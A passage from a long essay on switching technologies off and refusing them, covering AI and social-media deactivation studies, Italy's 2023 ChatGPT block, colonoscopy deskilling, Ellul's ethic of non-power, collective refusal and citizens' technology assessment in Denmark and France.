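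Nordmann thinks switching a system off is useful mainly because it jolts people. He compares the method to the critic Walter Benjamin's dialectical images, which put two incompatible worlds into one picture so that neither looks natural any more. Winner's driver and walker trying to arrange a dinner are an example. On this reading, people may not need to disconnect anything, because a thought experiment or a film can also jolt them. Nordmann also counts the Covid pandemic as a kind of huge Luddite experiment.

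This is a good account of how someone might start to question a technology, but it gives up the main advantage of disconnecting, which is finding out what people actually miss. They are often wrong about this beforehand, and a thought experiment about life without a phone relies on the same guesses that a week without one would test.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers have since run versions of Winner's first experiment with control groups. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users gained about an hour a day and spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Their well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also became less politically polarised and knew less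 about the news.

After the experiment, the people who had gone without Facebook used it much less than the control group did, and they asked for less money to give it up again. This supports Winner's case for trying to switch a system off, since a few weeks without Facebook changed what people thought it was worth.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI between May and July 2026, reported that year in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Half went without AI assistants for two weeks and half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked each ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

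Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks, yet the two-week group became less lonely relative to the other group. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person, and their working hours did not change significantly. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they could use AI again. Winner hoped to uncover effects like this, which nobody had chosen and few would expect from a product that answers questions.

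The evidence has weak points. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, so those who remained in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Of those in the two-week group who finished, 19% had used AI when they shouldn't have. Hours of work also don't measure how much anyone got done. And people who couldn't do their jobs without AI are unlikely to have agreed to stop for $40 a week.

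The study closest to Winner's classroom exercise is much smaller. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, some of them students, to go four working days without language models and note in a diary each time they wanted to use one. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take, and some postponed work until the study ended. They were reluctant to ask other people for help, partly because Korean slang mocks anyone who asks easily searchable questions as a "finger prince" or "princess". But two found human help more useful than the AI's, and several felt their work was their own again.

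One student who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT said she would not have joined the study if one had been due. Any study that relies on volunteers has this problem, because people who can choose when to disconnect will choose a week when they can manage without the system, and so will look less dependent than they are.

The participants also disconnected one at a time, while everyone around them carried on. One man's professor had been telling him to use a language model to get his paperwork over with. If the whole laboratory had stopped together, as Winner recommended, it could have moved its deadlines and found out which paperwork anyone needed.

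### The month Italy blocked ChatGPT

A government ban also affects people who would never volunteer. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned at the end of the month. Researchers could use public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code, to compare the work of Italian programmers with that of programmers in countries where access had not changed.

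Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before the block and four after it. Experienced programmers produced about as much overall as before, but resolved slightly fewer routine problems. In the first two working days without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce anything at all, and the quality of their work rose. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's code then contained many errors, which beginners found hard to spot and fix.

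*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal during all four weeks of the block, the eight weeks before it and the four after. It found that losing ChatGPT cut programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Output fell most among beginners, the group that had seemed to benefit in the shorter study.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short, because software goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. This is plausible, since a programmer who loses a tool on Monday can spend the week completing nearly finished work. But the two studies also used different comparison countries and measured output differently. The first version of the four-day study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that software releases dropped for two working days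 and then recovered. I am inclined to trust the longer study on lasting effects, but research on this one block has now produced three different accounts of who gained and who lost.

Neither study measured life without AI, because GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, and rival chatbots still worked during the block, and some Italians got round the ban by disguising their location. The results are also dated. The ChatGPT of 2023 mostly answered questions and suggested pieces of code, so programmers who hand whole tasks to today's AI agents would probably lose more from a similar block.

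*A cautionary tale* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2023) describes a study of Italian share prices during the same month, which concluded that the ban had hurt firms' productivity. But share prices depend on what investors expect, so they are weaker evidence than the programmers' own output.

The block also led OpenAI to change ChatGPT. To return to Italy, the company gave users more information about how it handled their data and a way to object to its use in training. The regulator had disconnected the system to gain leverage rather than to learn about it, and it gained some influence over how the product worked. Winner's method does not include disconnecting a system for leverage, although this does more to change who makes decisions than keeping a diary does.

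### Waiting for an outage

AI services also have unplanned outages. According to Singapore Management University, ChatGPT outages reduced stock trading by roughly 10% of its average volume. Earlier research had found a fall of 3 to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers. Using 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024, the economist Xiaoxue He concluded in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* that AI leads small investors to trade alike, creating a new risk for the market as a whole. A single investor couldn't easily discover this by giving up ChatGPT, because the effect comes from many people using it at once.

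Such opportunities have become more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the network-monitoring company Ookla counted the days when complaints about an AI service exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four major services, Ookla found six such days in the first three months of 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026, 39 of them involving Anthropic's Claude.

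An organisation could use these failures to run Winner's second experiment without switching anything off. It would decide in advance what to record, such as which tasks stop, who takes over and what mistakes they make. But if an outage lasts only an hour or two, many people will just wait for it to end.

### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has produced the best evidence on whether people lose skills that they hand over to AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

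Budzyń and colleagues, as summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The number of advanced adenomas they found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

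Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that seasonal changes could have contributed. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skills.

In a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then with the AI completely removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

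| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. But the less experienced doctors did their final examinations about 17 months after their first ones, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The result for experienced doctors is also too imprecise to rule out a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

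Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. If that explains the difference in results, the Polish result matters more to a hospital that plans to keep its AI, because an outage will affect doctors who were using the system the day before.

Zhou's own unit at Stanford tested an AI system for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The unit did not keep the system, though it was still discussing the matter in 2025. This is close to what Winner wanted, since the people who ran the comparison also decided what to do next. Going back to working without the system was also easy after only three months.

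### What a few weeks can't show

Giving up a technology gets harder once the surroundings have changed to suit it. If everyone in Los Angeles stopped driving for a month, they would learn how much they depended on cars, but shops and employers would not move back within walking distance that quickly. The month would look like a disaster, and supporters of the car could cite it as proof that the city needs cars. A short disconnection therefore shows the disruption caused by stopping suddenly much better than it shows what life would be like after people had adapted.

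A single shutdown test can also miss harm that builds up slowly. If a company's junior lawyers stop drafting contracts, the senior lawyers can cover for a failed AI system this year because they learned the work before it arrived. The company may not discover the problem until the senior lawyers retire. Repeating the test every year would reveal the decline.

The most important systems usually can't be stopped safely. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots at the controls had never trained to fly by hand at that altitude. They put a working aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died.

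### Practising without the machine

Airlines deal with this by disconnecting the automation in a simulator, where mistakes hurt no one. In 2014, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of this kind with sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A drill that tested only their handling of the controls would have missed most of the problem.

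Hospitals rehearse for computer failures by working on paper. Such a drill can show whether staff know where the forms are, whether they can still calculate a dose, and how many patients they can treat in a day. It shows less about how they would cope with an unexpected failure, since they usually know that the drill is coming and that it will end.

An organisation that uses AI on a stream of similar cases can withhold it from a small random share and compare the results. This would detect fading skills earlier than an annual drill would, without stopping the whole service. But where the AI helps, the people whose cases go without it are worse off. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found growths in noticeably fewer patients when they worked without AI. A hospital could reduce this harm by having a second doctor check those examinations with the AI afterwards.

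Drills have been much more widely adopted than Winner's agreed shutdowns, and in aviation they have lasted for decades, because regulators require them and their purpose is obvious. They give staff little say over whether to use the automation, but they preserve the ability to work without it, which anyone who wants that choice later will need. An office cannot hold such a drill once it has let go of everyone who knew how to do the work.

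## Can personal refusal change a technological society?

Winner's agreed shutdowns end with a decision about whether to resume using the system, but Ellul was more interested in people who keep refusing. He put most of his answer, a principled personal non-conformism, in his theological works. Many readers take him for a fatalist because *The Technological Society*, which he meant as a diagnosis, describes technique spreading into every part of life and offers no way out.

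### An ethic of non-power

Ellul thought people were least free when they felt sure that nothing influenced them. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book based on radio interviews, he gave the example of a television owner who says he can switch off the set whenever he likes. Ellul replied that the man's acquaintances will discuss last night's programme in the morning, and that after a day of dull, repetitive work he has few other ways to unwind. Someone who recognises these pressures can begin to resist them, but is still subject to them. In the foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul called overcoming such a necessity an act of freedom. He admitted he did not yet know how people could do this with technique as a whole.

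Ellul went further in *The New Demons* (1973), arguing that modern people had transferred to technique the reverence they once gave to nature and to God, and that this reverence enslaved them more than the machines did. Denying technique its sacred status means treating a new motorway or computer system as an ordinary object with drawbacks, and asking whether anyone needs it. According to Christianity Today's *Jacques Ellul* (1984), his larger purpose was to call people away from such "petty gods" to the God who frees them in Christ.

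Ellul's ethic of non-power means choosing not to do everything one can. It differs from powerlessness, because only someone who has a power can decline to use it. The Christian model is Jesus, who says at his arrest in Matthew's gospel that he could call on twelve legions of angels, but does not call them. An engineer practises non-power if she could build a feature that lets managers read their employees' private messages but chooses not to. Ellul thought technique followed the opposite rule, that whatever can be done will be done. He drafted much of *Theology and Technique*, subtitled "Toward an Ethic of Non-Power", in the 1970s, and relatives and scholars assembled it after his death.

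If technique shapes people's reason and desires, they can hardly reason their way out of it unaided. Ellul answered that freedom comes from God, who stands outside the system. A reader without his faith can still practise non-power, but has to assume that technique shapes people less than Ellul usually said.

Ellul also took refusal well beyond private habits. In *Anarchy and Christianity* (1988), he extended conscientious objection from military service to "all the demands and obligations imposed by our society" (quoted in Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution*, 2023). Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three Americans between 1985 and 1995, based a violent programme on a similar diagnosis, but Ellul's ethic rules out violence.

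### Why he distrusted political programmes

Ellul recalled that he and other members of small wartime groups had hoped for a revolution in 1944, but General de Gaulle and the old parties restored the usual kind of republic. He left politics in 1947, convinced that elected politicians were powerless against their own officials. The following year, in *Presence in the Modern World*, he dismissed the revolutions that communists and fascists wanted as superficial.

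Ellul also argued more generally that a government able to master technique and reorganise society around it would have to be the most totalitarian and technical ever imagined. A movement large enough to win power faces a smaller version of the same problem, since it needs polling, advertising and professional management, which are all techniques. He cited Sweden, where a party that had beaten the Socialists on an antinuclear platform found it could not keep its promise.

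That example is weaker evidence than Ellul thought. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Ordinary politics can evidently stop a particular technology, even after the money has been spent. Ellul could reply, correctly, that Austria went on pursuing efficiency everywhere else, but none of the remedies in his books has changed that either.

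### The fight over the Aquitaine coast

Ellul concentrated on local work. From 1958 he spent almost twenty years helping young people in trouble with the law. He spent fifteen more trying to turn the French Reformed Church into a force for social change, and judged that he had failed. His best-known campaign began with his friend Bernard Charbonneau, a geography teacher who had persuaded him in the 1930s that technique was the decisive fact of the age.

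In 1967 the French state set up a mission to develop the Aquitaine coast, south-west of Bordeaux, for tourism. Its 1972 plan divided the coast into nine building zones with natural areas between them, and revived an old idea for a canal linking the coastal lakes. Charbonneau chaired a defence committee from 1973 to 1977. *The Ecological Praxis of Bernard Charbonneau*, a study of his papers, records that he called the plan an act of colonisation by Paris. Ellul enjoyed the fight because it set him against technical experts, bureaucrats and capitalists at once.

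Most of the canal was never built. *L'aménagement de la côte aquitaine* (Davant and Froidefond, 2018) recounts that the authorities spent 2.5 million francs on a study and opened one short stretch. SEPANSO, a separate environmental federation, then showed that algae typical of polluted water were spreading into a lake that supplied drinking water, and the authorities sealed the canal.

It is harder to say who saved the rest of the coast. Davant had led SEPANSO's campaigns, yet he and Froidefond write that the region avoided the worst largely because the economy turned down after the second oil shock. Campaigners have reason to claim such a victory, so the admission is credible. A Green politician, in a speech archived by the French Green party (EELV 2006), instead credited the state mission and the persistence of associations, especially SEPANSO.

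Ellul and Charbonneau's committee took part in the official consultation, at a time when consulting such groups was new. But the campaigners' influence depended on the mission, which the state could dissolve. The mission closed in 1988 and planning passed to local councils, and Davant and Froidefond say that the associations then had fewer and fewer officials to talk to. Mayors allowed so much building on the dunes that by 2018 erosion threatened some 5,800 homes.

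### Why one refusal rarely leads to another

The television owner's example shows why refusing alone is hard. His choice to watch slightly disadvantages his colleagues, because they can be left out of one more conversation, and their choice to watch disadvantages him too.

Suppose 100 people work in an office and each can start answering messages at night. Anyone who does gains 3 points by impressing the boss, but each of the other 99 loses 0.1 points because the boss comes to expect it of everybody. If *n* of the others do it, someone who joins them ends up with 3 − 0.1*n*, and someone who refuses ends up with −0.1*n*.

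| Others who answer at night | Result for someone who joins in | Result for someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| 60 | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| 99 | −6.9 | −9.9 |

Each person does 3 points better by joining in, whatever the others do. But if all 100 people join in, each ends up at −6.9, which is worse than if nobody had joined.

A person who refuses alone loses 3 points and saves the other 99 people a total of 9.9. This is generous, but it gives nobody else a reason to refuse, because the next person would also lose 3 points. Example alone therefore won't spread the practice.

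A pact to refuse can work where setting an example fails. If 31 people refuse together while the other 69 carry on, each refuser ends up at −6.9, exactly where they started. With 32 or more, every member comes out ahead. But the pact needs some way to keep its members, because each of them could still gain 3 by quietly breaking it, and those who never joined do better than those who did.

### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

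Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such a trap among more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked active users how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. Then they described a larger shutdown covering all participating students at the same university, which they would carry out only if two thirds of the students there signed up. The table shows the average answers.

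| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to quit when the other participants are also being paid to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Payment offered for all participants to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The same people who wanted $55 to leave TikTok by themselves would have paid an average of $24 for everybody to leave. When researchers asked them why they used an app they would rather live without, they most often cited fear of missing out.

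Users were more divided than the averages suggest. About 60% of TikTok users were willing to pay for a general shutdown, but only 46% of Instagram users were. Roughly half of those who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, so the sample also leans towards people who could imagine quitting. Instagram users put the chance that the campus shutdown would happen at about 45%, so some may have answered carelessly. However, those who thought it likelier wanted it more. To check that students weren't just expressing dislike of technology companies, the researchers put the same questions to users of map apps. On average, these users wanted to keep their maps.

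In one respect the students were less trapped than the office workers. The payment they wanted for leaving TikTok fell from $55 to $39 when others were leaving too, so each departure makes the next a little easier. But $39 is still a high price for someone who would prefer the app not to exist. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues discuss taxes, restrictions on children's use and voluntary schemes that help people quit together.

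American families who sign the Wait Until 8th pledge promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the same grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

### People who decline to use AI

Refusing to use AI at work used to have very little effect on a worker's pay. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations such as teaching, accounting and journalism, and matched their answers to official pay records. By the end of 2024, using chatbots had made no measurable difference to workers' earnings or hours, and the data ruled out an average effect of more than about 2%.

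Refusing AI has probably become a greater disadvantage. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they were allowed AI, so refusing it would have saved them time. When METR tested some of the same people again later that year, they took about 18% less time with AI. The second estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, even for a study. Today's systems can do far more than the ones used in either study.

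Some employers punish refusal directly. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said in 2025 that he had given his engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools, and had fired some who had no good reason for not using them.

In experiments published in 2025, the Duke University researchers Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people judged a worker who used AI to be lazier and less competent than one who used other kinds of help. That gives people who refuse to use AI an advantage, but perhaps a temporary one. In a hiring exercise, managers who never used AI preferred candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often preferred candidates who did. As more managers start using AI, a refuser's chances of being hired get worse, even if nothing about the refuser has changed.

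Students face the same pressure. In a 2025 survey of British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 92% used AI in some form, up from 66% a year earlier. Ohio State University requires AI training for every undergraduate who entered from autumn 2025, so students there can't avoid it altogether. Students who refuse to let AI do their coursework may still benefit later, because those with unrestricted GPT-4 did badly in exams without it. But an employer who looks only at coursework grades can't tell which students did their own work.

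### Refusing as a group

The Amish, a Christian community of about 400,000 people in North America, have kept up group refusal for longer than anyone else in this history, though they refuse only some technologies. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, has its own rules, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. In many districts people may ride in a car but not own one, because owners would drive away from their neighbours. They may share a telephone in a shed at the end of a lane but not keep one in the house, where calls would replace visits. Some districts have accepted solar panels and electric bicycles after watching what happened to the families who tried them.

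These rules remove most of the penalty for refusing. When nobody nearby has a telephone at home, people still drop in, and a family without one misses little. The practice has also lasted. The population doubles about every twenty years, and most children choose to join as adults.

The Amish way of limiting technology requires a discipline that few other people would accept. Even relatives may shun a baptised member who persistently breaks the rules, and children normally leave school at about 14, which makes it harder for them to live anywhere else. The community also relies on outsiders for hospitals and drivers. Its members have more say over which technologies they live with than almost anyone in the surrounding society, but they have not tried to change that society.

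A trade union can get some of the same protection without a shared religion. After a 148-day strike in 2023, American film and television writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. A writer who refused alone could have lost the job to someone willing to use it.

Residents near proposed data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are in an even stronger position because developers often need a local permit. The energy news site Heatmap counted at least 25 American projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have drawn 4.7 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The research group Data Center Watch estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of projects in the second quarter of 2025.

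Most of these residents were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and many presumably use AI themselves. Developers can also get round their victories easily. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a project that would have used city water. The developer went ahead with plans for the same site outside the city limits, using a cooling system that needs much less water. The opposition improved the design but did not stop the project. Local opposition has also affected company policy. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for power that its data centres would not raise their neighbours' bills, and to stop asking for cuts in local property taxes. Residents have gained some power over where and on what terms companies build, but none over what the AI does.

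### What dropping out achieved

Winner thought little of personal refusal as a way to change society. He included Ellul's call to the defiant individual among the remedies that seemed trivial compared with the problem they had to overcome. His evidence was the counterculture of the late 1960s. Its members had expected dropping out to produce a better way of living, but they left the technical networks around them intact. He would presumably have said the same of Mumford's call to walk out of the system.

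Ellul drew a more hopeful lesson from the same events. He had believed that people were too trapped in the technical system to resist it, but he said that 1968 and the hippies had made him less pessimistic because they showed that technique had not fully conditioned people. Ellul was asking whether people could still rebel at all, while Winner was asking whether the rebels had changed the structures.

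One defence of Ellul is that he sought personal freedom first and social reform second. An engineer who refuses to build a surveillance system has acted freely even if a colleague builds it the next day, so her refusal shouldn't be judged by how many people follow her. This defence is fair to his ethics, but he sometimes judged his own work by its social effects. He had wanted his church to be a leaven that would change society, and he called the attempt a failure because it didn't.

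His television example also makes it hard to separate the two aims. If a man can't ignore television because everyone he meets talks about it, his freedom depends partly on what they do, and he needs some of them to switch off too. Ellul seems to have recognised this in practice, since he placed his hopes in neighbourhood associations, antinuclear groups and the women's movement rather than in isolated individuals.

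In his objection, Winner undervalues the people who act before a group exists. A parent who signs the phone pledge risks almost nothing, because it does not bind anyone until ten families have signed. Charbonneau had no such protection when he began warning his friends about technique in 1934, almost forty years before he chaired a committee.

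## Did citizens' technology assessment change decisions?

Unlike Charbonneau's committee, which spoke for people who had already taken sides, citizens' technology assessment gathers advice from people with no stake in the outcome, ideally before the important choices have been made. It grew out of an older kind of assessment by experts, which the US Congress made official in 1972 when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

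### Advice without the public

The OTA studied subjects such as computing, energy and transport for Congress. *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010) puts the office's annual budget at about $31 million, adjusted for inflation, which paid for 20 to 30 assessments. A typical study took two years and cost between $700,000 and $1.4 million. The office documented one case in which a study helped the government save more than $500 million.

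Its advisers were experts and representatives of organised groups such as companies and environmental campaigns. Staff often said this already made the work participatory. Richard Sclove, who founded the Loka Institute to campaign for public involvement in science, disagreed. He pointed out that air conditioning, window screens, cars and streets without sidewalks had all helped to stop American neighbours talking to each other. If an advisory committee had studied these things in advance, a consumer advocate would have asked about prices, a trade unionist about wages and an environmentalist about air pollution, but nobody would have asked about conversation between neighbours. Ordinary citizens might have missed this too, since few people who bought an air conditioner foresaw the effect, but at least they would not have been there to represent another interest.

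Winner attended a couple of the office's meetings. At one, on the privacy of computer data, scholars sat at the tables and observers, many of them from business, sat around them. He recalls that the observers did not object to technology assessment as long as Congress did not use it to limit companies' plans. Sympathetic outsiders repeatedly proposed that the office admit ordinary citizens, but without success. Winner attributes this to the office's legal role, which was to advise Congress.

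Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and the new majority, led in the House by Newt Gingrich, ended the OTA's funding the following year. Winner attributes this to a free-market politics that regarded any public say over technology as interference with business. That is a reasonable explanation of the closure, but not of why Democrats failed to reverse it. Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2004, 56 Democrats helped defeat a $30 million plan for a similar centre inside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Another attempt failed in 2009, when Democrats controlled both houses. Opponents argued that existing agencies could do the job. The Government Accountability Office has done more of it since setting up a larger science and technology team in 2019, but that team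 also relies mainly on experts.

### Four days in the Danish parliament

Denmark's parliament created the Danish Board of Technology in 1986. Between 1987 and 2005, the Board held 24 consensus conferences to involve the public in assessing technology. Sclove describes the procedure in detail.

The Board first chose a topic that parliament would soon have to deal with, such as food irradiation, infertility or the future of the private car. It looked for topics broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. A steering committee oversaw the preparations and might include an academic, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public-interest group.

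The Board recruited the lay panel by advertising in newspapers or writing to about 2,000 randomly chosen people. Anyone interested sent in a one-page letter. From the 100 to 200 replies, the Board picked about 15 people from varied backgrounds who had no special knowledge of the subject and no particular interest in it. The panel was not a random sample of Danes, because most people don't answer such invitations.

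The panel spent two weekends preparing. On the first, members discussed a background paper and began drafting questions. The Board used these questions to choose the experts, who included ethicists and representatives of interest groups as well as scientists. On the second, the panel read more and refined its questions. The experts then wrote short answers in plain language.

The conference lasted four days and was open to the public. The conference on infertility, for example, brought 13 lay members to the parliament building from 29 October to 1 November 1993, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of such exercises. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second, the panel cross-examined the experts, then worked on its report without them until the end of the third day. On the last morning, the experts could correct factual errors in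 the report but not comment on anything else. The panel then presented its report, usually 15 to 30 pages long, to the national press.

The panel at a consensus conference did not have to agree on everything, and reports often listed the points on which members remained divided. Each member gave up seven or eight days. A typical European conference cost about $290,000, less than half as much as even a cheap OTA study.

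The two methods produced very different reports on human gene mapping. In 1988 the OTA published a 218-page study with one 11-page chapter on ethics. It considered the core issue to be how to divide money between this and other biomedical research. A year later, a Danish panel put social and ethical concerns first. Its members recalled the eugenics of the 1930s, and 14 of the 15 wanted a law against most screening of fetuses for conditions such as colour-blindness or left-handedness. Sclove, who makes the comparison, prefers the Danish report but concedes that the OTA supplied much more technical detail.

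### Did parliament listen?

Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing three Danish policies. Parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance. It kept genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme. It also banned food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill microbes, except on dry spices.

The irradiation ban is the best example of a government following a panel's advice, because the policy was so specific and a panel of 15 Danes had met on exactly that question in 1989. Even so, the panel may not have been decisive. When the European Union listed the foods that every member state had to allow companies to irradiate, in 1999, it included only dried herbs, spices and seasonings. Politicians elsewhere evidently found the same compromise attractive without consulting the Danish panel.

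In 2007 the British sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote that the Danish parliament routinely considered the panels' findings and that they had directly influenced its decisions. Horst and Irwin, two researchers working in Denmark, quote this in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge* (2010) and reply that it is very hard to find recommendations that went straight into public policy. Their disagreement with Sclove is partly about dates, since all three of his examples come from the first few years. It is also about how strong the evidence has to be, because finding a law that agrees with a panel's report is much easier than showing that parliament would otherwise have passed a different one.

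The most direct evidence comes from politicians. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth and polled the public. According to Sclove, the members were generally appreciative, and several eagerly took conference reports down from their office shelves. Sclove also cites surveys from 1995 in which about 35% of Danes were acquainted with the conferences, a high figure given that only a few hundred people had taken part directly. But politicians who value a report may still vote with their party. Joss concluded that such panels help elected institutions assess technology but cannot replace them, and that they work best where civil society is strong and articulate.

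Denmark met that condition unusually well. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the Board also subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology. Horst and Irwin trace the country's enthusiasm for public debate to N. F. S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest and politician whose followers founded schools where farmers learned through conversation. In that tradition, ordinary people understand the common good better than specialists do. A 1991 European Commission study found that a larger share of Danes than of other Europeans understood and supported their country's biotechnology policy. This can't safely be credited to the panels alone, because the local debates and a century of such schooling may also have contributed.

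Citizens' panels also influenced companies. In the early 1990s the Danish firm Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research strategy after a panel condemned designing animals to withstand factory farming but supported using genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. The company was free to ignore the panel, but it had an obvious commercial interest in knowing which products Danes would object to.

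### Modified maize in France

By 2010 people in at least 16 other countries had tried the Danish method. In *Between Consensus and Citizens*, Marris and Joly (1999) counted 19 conferences outside Denmark by the end of 1999, 12 of them on genetic technologies. Scientists had produced the first genetically modified plant in 1983 and farmers were growing such crops on a large scale by 1996, so most of these panels met after companies had made the main technical and commercial choices. Marris and Joly suspect that governments wanted a way out of a public row more than they wanted early advice.

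In November 1997 the French government announced that farmers could grow a genetically modified maize made by Novartis. At the same press conference it promised a public debate on modified crops, with a citizens' conference that took place in 1998. Eight campaign groups called this a fait accompli, intended to "make acceptable a decision which has already been pronounced upon."

The organisers then made the critics more suspicious. A parliamentary office ran the conference under the direction of Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a Socialist deputy. It kept campaigners and companies off the steering committee, hired a marketing agency to recruit the panel, and at first planned to keep the committee's membership secret. It also prepared the conference in six months, about half the time the Danish Board considered necessary, and held it during the football World Cup in France.

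The committee used Le Déaut's earlier interviews with experts to decide which themes the panel's teachers should cover, "even if they seem to you unimportant or complex." A panel can hardly give an independent answer if someone else has chosen the question. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares this conference with a Swiss one on electricity, held a month earlier, and finds that how democratic such an event is depends heavily on how the organisers first frame the issue.

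The French panel questioned 27 experts, then wrote its report in 20 hours overnight. Its members did not oppose modified crops outright, but they set conditions. The table compares some of these conditions with what the government announced five weeks later and what it had done by the end of 1999.

| What the panel asked for | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Reliable labels, with modified and ordinary crops traceable through the food chain | Promised both, but had got no further than studies and plans |
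| Representatives of society in the regulatory system | Promised more openness, but made no major reform |
| More public research on ecological risks | Provided substantial new money |
| No antibiotic marker genes | Refused a general ban and decided case by case |
| A moratorium until its conditions were met (part of the panel only) | Suspended crops such as oilseed rape for two years, but approved two more kinds of maize |

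Antibiotic marker genes help laboratories identify the plant cells they have modified. The worry was that bacteria might pick up the genes and become resistant to treatment. The government judged this risk minor compared with the overuse of antibiotics in medicine and farming, and overruled the panel. This was the clearest case of the government rejecting the panel's advice. Most of its other decisions closely matched what it had announced in November, before it recruited any panel members.

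### Did the panel only lend its name?

On these facts, the campaigners were largely right about the summer of 1998. The government had chosen its policy before the conference and kept it afterwards. Senior officials told Marris and Joly that the panel had backed them up, which is what one would expect them to say if they had wanted the panel for its approval. The government never replied explicitly to the citizens' report.

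Marris and Joly nevertheless defend the conference. Not everyone in the government had accepted the stricter policy of November 1997, and the panel's support strengthened the ministers and officials who wanted it. The months of waiting also forced supermarkets, food companies and research institutes to state their positions publicly. In June 1999 France led a successful push to suspend new approvals of modified crops across the European Union. The Union later decided to phase out any marker genes that might be harmful, and in 2003 it required labels and traceability, much as the panel had wanted. Many governments negotiated these European laws, so the panel can't take much credit for them, but its requests were clearly practical.

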